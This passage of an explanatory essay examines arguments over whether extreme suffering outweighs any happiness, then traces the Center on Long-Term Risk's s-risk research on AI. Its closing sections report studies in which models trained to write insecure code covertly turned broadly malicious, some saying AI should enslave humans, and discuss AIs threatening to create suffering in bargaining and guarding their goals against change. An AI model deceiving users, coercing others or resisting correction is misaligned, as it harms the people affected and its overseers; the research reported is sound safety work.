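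That leaves replacement. Tomasik suggests that the brain may shift to fundamentally different dynamics at some point along the chain, so that a one-degree step could matter enormously. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post compares this to physics, where a trillion low-frequency radio waves will never displace an electron as a single gamma ray can, and adds that a dust speck and torture excite different nerve fibres. But the fibres that signal painful heat start firing not far above the temperature of a hot bath, so a threshold there would put an ordinary scald in the same class as the lava. A defender needs an equally abrupt change much higher up the scale. Besides, Bentham's Bulldog claims that a trillion people's mild pains can matter more than one person's agony, not that they add up to an agony that someone feels.

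Knutsson denies that the threshold has to be sharp. Some people are bald and others are not, though no single hair makes the difference, and extreme suffering may differ from mild suffering in the same way. He adds that a defender need not call extreme suffering "infinitely worse" than mild suffering, only say that no number of mild pains would be as bad. This is reasonable, but a vague threshold does not stop the chain by itself. If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity the hot water at the end is worse than the extreme suffering at the start. To avoid this, the defender has to say that for some steps in the middle, there is no fact about whether things get worse. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that badness can be vague in this way. Tomasik sees a further risk in treating unbearability as a matter of degree, because even a dust speck may then be unbearable to a minuscule degree,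 and enough specks would matter more than fifty years of torture.

The sufferer's consent might supply the line. Tomasik imagines offering someone a large reward for spending a minute in water at a given temperature, with a button that ends the pain but forfeits the reward. At 40°C they would presumably last the minute, and at 150°C they probably wouldn't. If we could run a perfect simulation of the person at every whole degree, which he says would be extremely unethical, we would find exactly where they gave up. There might be several such points. For example, the person might press the button at 55, 57 and 58 degrees and at everything above 60.

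This explains where the line falls but doesn't remove the problem with having one. The person who gives up at 61 degrees feels almost the same pain as the people who hold out at 60, so it is hard to believe that this one person's pain matters more than the pain of any number of the others. The line would also move with the size of the reward, so changing the reward could change whether a pain counts as one that nothing can outweigh. Tomasik concedes that believers in a threshold would ultimately just have to pick one.

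Knutsson also describes a view that needs no jump between similar pains. Suppose the total value of happiness can never exceed a million units, however much of it there is. Then no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering worth minus two million. This view denies, at least for happiness, Tomasik's assumption that value grows in proportion to the number of experiences. But if mild pains still add up without limit, enough headaches will also reach minus two million, so extreme suffering would not be the only kind that happiness can't outweigh.

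Bentham's Bulldog gives another argument, adapted from the philosopher Michael Huemer, that does not rely on small steps in pain. Suppose you can either spare everyone on Earth a painfully stubbed toe or take a one-in-N chance of saving one person from torture, where N is unimaginably large. Sparing the toes seems clearly better. Now suppose the same choice arises in N separate galaxies. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy, and what happens in one has no bearing on the others, then it is better to spare the toes in all of them. But taking the chance in every galaxy would prevent about one torture on average, so some number of stubbed toes is worse than a torture.

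A defender can resist this by insisting that even a one-in-N chance of preventing torture is worth more than protecting everyone's toes. But every ordinary choice carries some tiny risk of agony, so the defender would have to compare those risks before considering anything milder, even when choosing a walking route to work.

### Bliss, torture and pinpricks

In Ord's simplest case, a utopia is about to lose almost all its joy, leaving people with no pleasures except muzak and potatoes. Nobody will suffer either way, so a pure negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. If the loss would keep one inhabitant from pricking her thumb on a rose thorn, the pure negative utilitarian must cause the loss.

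Defenders often answer such cases by pointing to something equally bad that classical utilitarians must accept. In a draft paper, *Against Negative Utilitarianism* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a case meant to have no such counterpart, called Bliss versus Torture. In outcome A, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person gets a century of torture, and everyone else gets a century without pleasure or pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a pure negative utilitarian must choose B. Yet A seems better for everyone, including the worst off, and it contains no torture.

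The case counts against the view that all pains add up and happiness has no weight. Believers in a lexical threshold can choose A, because they hold that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture. Negative-leaning utilitarians can also choose A. Even if they give suffering a million times the weight of happiness, a century of bliss counts for as much as 53 minutes of it would at equal weights, which is more than enough to outweigh a pinprick.

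Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* that classical utilitarianism has worse implications. One of his cases offers a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone has a century of neutral experience. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, and everyone else gets 50 years of torture, 50 years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. For a classical utilitarian, the 50 years of torture and the 50 years of pleasure cancel out. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture, so the classical utilitarian must choose the outcome in which everyone is tortured.

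That is at least as hard to accept as Gustafsson's result. A classical utilitarian might reply that pleasure as intense as torture would be better than we can imagine, and that some people would want such a life. Vinding cites a small, informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not endure one minute of intense suffering for any number of added happy years, though a slight majority didn't rule the trade out. A counterexample to classical utilitarianism does not show that pure negative utilitarianism is true, and Vinding himself concludes that the cases favour giving priority to extreme suffering.

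In a separate argument against that priority, Gustafsson compares two outcomes. In one, everyone gets a century of bliss, followed for one person by the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain just below that level. Anyone who believes in a sharp threshold must choose the second. Vinding suggests that this choice looks better if the threshold lies between mild discomfort and genuine pain. But then one moment of the mildest genuine pain is enough to rule out a century of bliss for everyone, which goes much further than Tomasik wants to. Vinding also replies that the argument doesn't apply to people whose threshold is not sharp. They do avoid the argument as stated, but they still have to account for the chain.

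Ord also appeals to everyday trades, such as sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. Knutsson replies that a healthy person running for a bus isn't clearly suffering, and that exercise and steady work tend to prevent worse suffering later. His reply addresses these examples, which fall far below Tomasik's threshold anyway, but not the case of the woman who would accept an hour of torture for fifty years of bliss.

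### Would it be better to end the world?

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would make destroying the world right. As Ord puts it, even a violent end would involve little suffering compared with the everyday suffering that would occur if the world went on. He adds that anyone who thinks the average life is bad on balance must believe that their own mother's death would be very good for her and that the best health service is the one that saves the fewest lives.

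According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955 against his own view that there are evils that no good can counterbalance. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Ord writes that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. But Hedenius came close, and Knutsson names several others who endorsed it or a similar view.

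For a pure negative utilitarian, any future suffering counts in favour of ending the world. For a believer in a lexical threshold, it is enough that ending the world would prevent one case of extreme suffering, which is practically certain. A negative-leaning utilitarian has to estimate how much happiness lies ahead, but at Tomasik's weight of a million to one the conclusion is the same. Tomasik's claim that the three types agree in practice therefore has to include this conclusion.

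Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians have no advantage here. If someone could painlessly kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who were slightly happier in total, a classical utilitarian would have to approve. Knutsson finds this more objectionable than what follows from negative utilitarianism. Others may feel that a world full of happy successors is less of a loss than an empty one, but the people in paradise are killed in either case. His argument only compares the two kinds of utilitarianism, so it isn't a reply to someone who rejects both because they think killing violates people's rights.

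Tomasik argues against acting on such conclusions on practical grounds. He warns in the essay against policies that most people find evil, and he argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that groups with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. He recommends tolerance, democracy, trade and global governance as ways to make compromise easier. In *Reasons to be nice to other value systems* (2015), he goes further and argues that we should help groups with other values when this requires little sacrifice, even if we care nothing for what they value, unless they refuse to cooperate. Nearly everyone wants the world to continue, so a person who followed this advice would not try to end it.

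These are good reasons in a world where many people can help or resist each other, but they don't apply to an imagined case in which one person can end everything painlessly and nobody else has a say. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”* separates the practical question from the theoretical one. It also points out that someone can give suffering priority and still hold other values that forbid destroying the world. Non-utilitarians can take that position, but a strict utilitarian of any kind has to accept the imagined case.

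### Support from population ethics

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, arrived at a similar view from premises that many people accept without being negative utilitarians. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, considers whole lives and asks which populations are better than others. He uses two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
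- However many wonderful lives we add to the world, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the result worse overall, even if each of those lives is only slightly bad.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are transitive, and that people whose lives are the same in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.

If one tortured life were no worse than some number *k* of slightly bad lives, then ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times *k* slightly bad ones. That contradicts the premise that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, so a single tortured life must also be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. Enough slightly bad lives would outweigh any given number of wonderful lives, and one tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives. So adding one tortured life makes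 the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives come with it.

Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion. He thinks its most serious problem is that it appears to make extinction desirable. One could soften this implication by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it, or by holding that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on which population is best. He still expects many readers to find the conclusion unacceptable and reject a premise. They could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, or hold that some lives are so good that they justify any number of slightly bad ones.

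Mogensen is also not persuaded by the kind of intuition Mayerfeld reports. He imagines the child of Omelas in a far-off country, where her misery no longer produces the city's happiness but the citizens would have to give up that happiness to save her. He does not find it obvious that they should.

His proof supports Tomasik's case by showing how hard it is to reject a threshold and keep other plausible beliefs. It does not answer the chain argument, because its premise about tortured lives already assumes that some suffering is worse than any amount of a milder kind. It also concerns whole lives, so it leaves open whether a good life can make up for an hour of torture within it.

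The basic principles of utilitarianism also don't imply that happiness can always outweigh suffering. Suppose we add up two scores across everyone in each outcome, one for the number of episodes of extreme suffering and one for all other happiness and suffering. We prefer the outcome with fewer extreme episodes and use the other score only to break ties. Someone who ranks outcomes this way can still be a utilitarian, because they care only about welfare, count everyone equally and try to bring about the best total.

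But this shows only that the view is consistent, and a ranking that put pinpricks first could be equally consistent. To show that extreme suffering should come first, a defender needs a further reason, such as the conviction that a fully informed person would refuse seventy years of the worst torture for any amount of bliss afterwards. Many people share that conviction. But someone who refuses ten billion years of bliss will probably refuse 10^100 years just as firmly, and they can't tell from the feeling whether no amount would be enough or the amount needed is too large to imagine.

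## How did this view shape suffering-focused ethics and the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on AI?

Thinkers from several traditions gave suffering priority long before Tomasik did. At most, he founded a recent movement within effective altruism, a community of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. His influence there came mainly from his other writings and from an institute he helped to start. There is little evidence that *The Horror of Suffering* had much effect.

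According to his entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Tomasik made the first explicit case for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate the money, and did perhaps more than anyone else to establish the field of wild animal welfare. A classical utilitarian can support both, since neither depends on the claim that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. The entry doesn't mention "The Horror of Suffering".

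Tomasik co-founded the Center on Long-Term Risk in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute. Volunteers did all its work that year, and in 2014 it spent only $28,422, according to its *Transparency* page. It took its present name in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. It belonged to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021 and has since been an independent charity in London. Tomasik is still an adviser.

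The Center has had some influence. In 2022 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours called s-risks, the risks of enormous suffering that the Center studies, a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry. A fundraising appeal, *Center on Long-Term Risk 2023 Fundraiser* (2023), lists the AI safety groups ARC and Redwood Research among the organisations that its former summer fellows later joined. But such appeals naturally mention successes, and the fellows' later jobs don't show whether they still prioritise preventing suffering.

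### Four intuitions behind the label

No source establishes who coined the term "suffering-focused ethics". In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016, last updated in 2019), the researcher Lukas Gloor bases the label on four intuitions and thinks any one of them can make suffering a moral priority.

The first intuition is that making existing people happy matters more than creating new happy people. Gloor imagines two planets, one empty and one with 1,000 miserable inhabitants. Given a choice between creating a million happy beings on the empty planet and helping the 1,000, many people would help the 1,000 first. They would be more troubled by creating miserable beings than by failing to create happy ones, so the intuition treats happiness and suffering differently in new lives.

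The second is that nothing can counterbalance suffering as bad as torture. Gloor offers a choice between dying painlessly now and enduring a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a perfect virtual reality. You would leave your family and projects behind, so you could not accept the torture for their sake. He takes a refusal to suggest that, for the person refusing, much larger amounts of happiness can't make up for torture. But forty years is only about 2,000 times as long as a week, so someone who gives torture 10,000 times the weight of an equal period of bliss would also refuse.

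Gloor accepts that some people would take the deal, but doubts that their choice settles what we may impose on others. A man on a beach might walk over hot sand to reach the sea. It is less obvious that he should run a computer that would create some painful hot-sand moments and many more happy swimming moments, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. The example does show that people accept pain partly for reasons to do with their own lives. But hot sand is much milder than torture, so anyone who refuses to run the computer is objecting to uncompensated pain in general, not only to extreme suffering.

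The third intuition is that happiness consists in the absence of suffering. In one thought experiment, a thousand monks are meditating in perfect contentment in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes, and you could release a gas that would make them euphoric until then. Releasing it might be nice, but it hardly seems urgent. Gloor concedes in a footnote that the case looks different if the monks are already euphoric and you would be returning them to mere contentment.

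Finally, Gloor suggests that the value of other goods levels off. Given a choice between ten billion perfectly happy people and a population a billion times larger in which everyone has some moments of strong suffering but a life still worth living, most people would probably choose the smaller population. Gloor explains this by arguing that more happiness matters less once there is plenty of it, while another being in agony is just as bad however many there already are. If so, suffering gains priority as happiness increases, and the intuition gives weaker support for putting suffering first in a world with little happiness.

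Tomasik's essay depends on the second intuition. His list of allies also touches on the first, through the Asymmetry, and on the third, through Buddhism. Gloor, who was at the same institute, discusses torture using the same Orwell passage about clutching at a rope, Camus line and Omelas story. Like Tomasik, he also divides a life into person-moments and mentions consent-based negative utilitarianism. But Gloor doesn't list the essay in his references, and the essay is undated, so the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

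The Center on Long-Term Risk's official position is milder than Tomasik's. The Center writes on its *About us* page that large amounts of happiness cannot "easily" outweigh extreme suffering, and it places this belief within a pluralism that allows for other values. Someone who thinks enough happiness could make up for torture can agree with that statement.

Tomasik also advises the Center for Reducing Suffering, which published Magnus Vinding's replies to critics. Vinding (2020) defends the position at length in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, and one chapter bases its argument for minimising extreme suffering on moral realism, which Tomasik rejects. So people can now join the movement without sharing his view of what morality is.

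### From suffering to AI

Tomasik applied his concern about suffering to the distant future in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2013). According to the summary in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, he expects space colonisation to increase total suffering. But many people want humanity to spread through space, so he recommends trying to make such a future good if it happens, without opposing what they want.

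In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Gloor say that Tomasik "essentially coined the term" s-risk. Tomasik's title contains the idea, but the abbreviation seems to date from their article. They first defined s-risks as events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Their current definition requires the suffering to be significant compared with the future suffering we could expect to influence. This excludes disasters that would meet the old definition but be trivial next to everything else that lay ahead.

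An s-risk need not make the future bad overall. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that adds 10^25 unhappy beings to a future with 10^35 happy ones, or ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. A classical utilitarian would regard this as a small flaw in a wonderful future. If the unhappy beings were in agony, someone who believes in a lexical threshold would regard it as a catastrophe that the others' happiness could not offset.

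The argument for focusing on AI starts with the possibility that, if our descendants settle space, far more beings will live in the future than have ever lived on Earth. Many of them might be digital minds, which could suffer on some theories of consciousness. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds that AI may determine what kind of future these beings live in. An AI system with fixed goals has a reason to stop anyone, including its own successors, from changing them. If one such system defeated its rivals, its goals could shape events for a very long time.

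A powerful AI could cause suffering without intending to. Althaus and Gloor mention fleets of worker robots and simulations of past life on Earth, which an AI indifferent to suffering might create because they were useful, even if they contained minds in pain. They compare this to evolution, which produced vast suffering among wild animals without aiming at it. Suffering could also be deliberate. If one side in a conflict cared about suffering and the other didn't, the second could threaten to create it to get its way. DiGiovanni calls the first kind of risk incidental and the second agential, and he adds natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on a huge scale because nobody intervenes.

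Tomasik's *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* describes another danger. An AI whose goals had nothing to do with ours might have little use for minds. But if its designers almost succeeded in giving it human values, it might fill space with minds, and one mistake about what is good for them could make their lives terrible. This is called a near miss. For someone whose main concern is suffering, partly succeeding at making AI do what we want could therefore be worse than failing completely.

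### Why the ethics alone does not select AI

Someone can accept everything Tomasik says about torture and still decide to work on something else. Suppose a donor cares only about preventing cases of extreme suffering and has $1 million to give. A charity that supplies morphine to dying patients would use the money to prevent 900 cases. A research group would use it to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The donor thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cause a trillion cases, so the expected number of cases is a billion. If the research removes a millionth of that risk, it prevents 1,000 cases on average, 100 more than the morphine would.

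All these numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the result:

| What the donor believes about the research | Cases prevented on average |
|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 |
| It removes only a ten-millionth of the risk | 100 |
| The catastrophe would cause a quadrillion cases | 1,000,000 |
| There is a 1 in 10 chance that the minds involved can suffer | 100 |
| It is 51% likely to reduce the risk by a millionth and 49% likely to increase it by as much | 20 |

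The donor's ethics are the same in every row, so her choice depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how many would suffer and how much the research would help. Althaus and Gloor are optimistic that such research can help. They argue that so few people work on s-risks that good opportunities probably remain, and that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than bringing about the best one.

Ethics matters more in the choice between reducing s-risks and preventing human extinction. Althaus and Gloor point out that preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than the ratio that person requires. They think the expected ratio is above one, and plausibly quite a bit higher, but far below the million to one that some effective altruists had suggested to them. If so, a longer future would be bad on average at Tomasik's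 weight of a million to one. Althaus and Gloor still recommend cooperating closely with people who work to prevent extinction, since both groups can gain.

### Would work on s-risks actually help?

DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer. The Center replies, in its summary of a paper on learning algorithms, that plausible theories of consciousness give some such systems a non-zero chance of being sentient. But that chance could be tiny, and the donor multiplies everything else in the calculation by it. Some s-risks involve only animals, for example if people spread wildlife to other planets, but the case for AI research would be much weaker if it rested on those alone.

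Critics also call the scenarios far-fetched. Althaus and Gloor answer that things could go wrong in many ways, so the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high even if each is unlikely. This argument works if the scenarios are largely independent, but worker robots, simulated ancestors and digital hostages all require digital minds that can suffer. If there can be no such minds, none of the three can happen. Althaus and Gloor also admit that an indifferent AI might create happy minds by accident, and DiGiovanni concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

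His example of factory farming is a better precedent. People killed about 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020, without wanting the animals to suffer. This makes it easier to believe that a powerful new technology could greatly increase suffering as a side effect, but it doesn't show that anyone fifty years earlier could have prevented the increase in killing.

The most damaging objection came from the Center's own executive director, Jesse Clifton, who stepped down in January 2025 because he had come to think that we are clueless about whether attempts to reduce s-risks lower or raise total suffering. He explained this in a joint announcement, *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (Clifton, Cook and Taylor, 2025). The other researchers on the conceptual team had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Such work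 could backfire. For example, making an AI less willing to fight might also make it easier to exploit, and others might then threaten it more often.

DiGiovanni describes two ways to address the problem. We could try to prevent conditions that would be very hard to reverse, which would only require predicting the near future. Or we could help later generations, who will know more, deal with the risks themselves. He admits that it may be hard to tell which lasting conditions are dangerous. He was also on the conceptual team that came to share Clifton's doubts.

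DiGiovanni, Clifton and two others proposed a different answer in *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises on its *Research* page. Roughly, when we have no idea what would be best for some of those our actions affect, we should set them aside and decide based on the rest. The four conclude that this favours helping beings in the near term over trying to influence the distant future. Clifton was as concerned about suffering as before, but he had changed his estimate of what would reduce it. He went part-time at the Center and took a second part-time job at the grantmaker Polaris Ventures, where he would lead animal welfare grants and help with AI grants. He isn't confident that work on animal welfare escapes the same doubts.

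Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and agreed that the low likelihood of s-risks makes it harder to find actions that reliably help. They still wanted the work to continue, and promised to reconsider the Center's strategy. That is a reasonable response from people who think the evidence is mixed, but it doesn't answer his argument.

### What the Center does now

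The Center on Long-Term Risk now tries to influence AI mostly through other people. It wrote in its *2025 Plans* that many promising ways to reduce s-risks involve the AI safety community, leading AI companies and government safety institutes. By December 2025 Taylor had left, Cook was managing director and Niels Warncke led the experiments. The Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* asked for $400,000 to hire more researchers and described work on when the Center's own projects might backfire.

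In an earlier plan, *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor proposed finding and measuring traits that could make AI systems more likely to cause suffering in a conflict. One is spite, which she defines as a preference for frustrating what others want. She was unsure whether tests on current models would reveal anything about much more powerful ones, and she expected the main benefit to be the skills the researchers gained.

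The Center has since shifted from measuring such traits to understanding how they arise and how to steer them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to go together, so that training a model to show one may bring out the others. The Center's researchers helped discover an example. A team trained language models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions in as many as half of cases, and some produced text saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

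Researchers at the Center also led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They instruct the model to show an unwanted trait during training and remove the instruction afterwards. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model told during training that it always spoke Spanish later answered in English, but still in capitals. According to the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the empirical team has decided to focus on malevolent personas.

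The other main project concerns bargaining between AIs. Suppose two systems each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either learns what the other has done. They can't both get it, and a destructive conflict may follow. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* studies changes to how they bargain that would leave both better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they could agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Or an AI could give its successor an extra goal, slightly more important to it than the original, so that an opponent would threaten that goal instead. If the extra goal were harmless to everyone else, nobody would suffer when the opponent carried out the threat.

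The Center hosted a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies might make such agreements more likely, and published the agenda in April. That summer, it said a staff shortage was holding the project back. Only one of its eight summer fellows was working on bargaining, while six worked on personas.

Very little of this work requires a suffering-focused view. A classical utilitarian also has strong reason to prevent wars between AIs, and OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the work on models that turn malicious. The Center's values show more clearly in the outcomes it prefers if an AI is misaligned. It would rather the AI be indifferent to us than malicious, and most people would agree. It would also rather the AI stay on Earth than spread through space. Someone who expected the AI's creations to be mostly happy, and thought their happiness could outweigh the suffering among them, might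 want it to spread.
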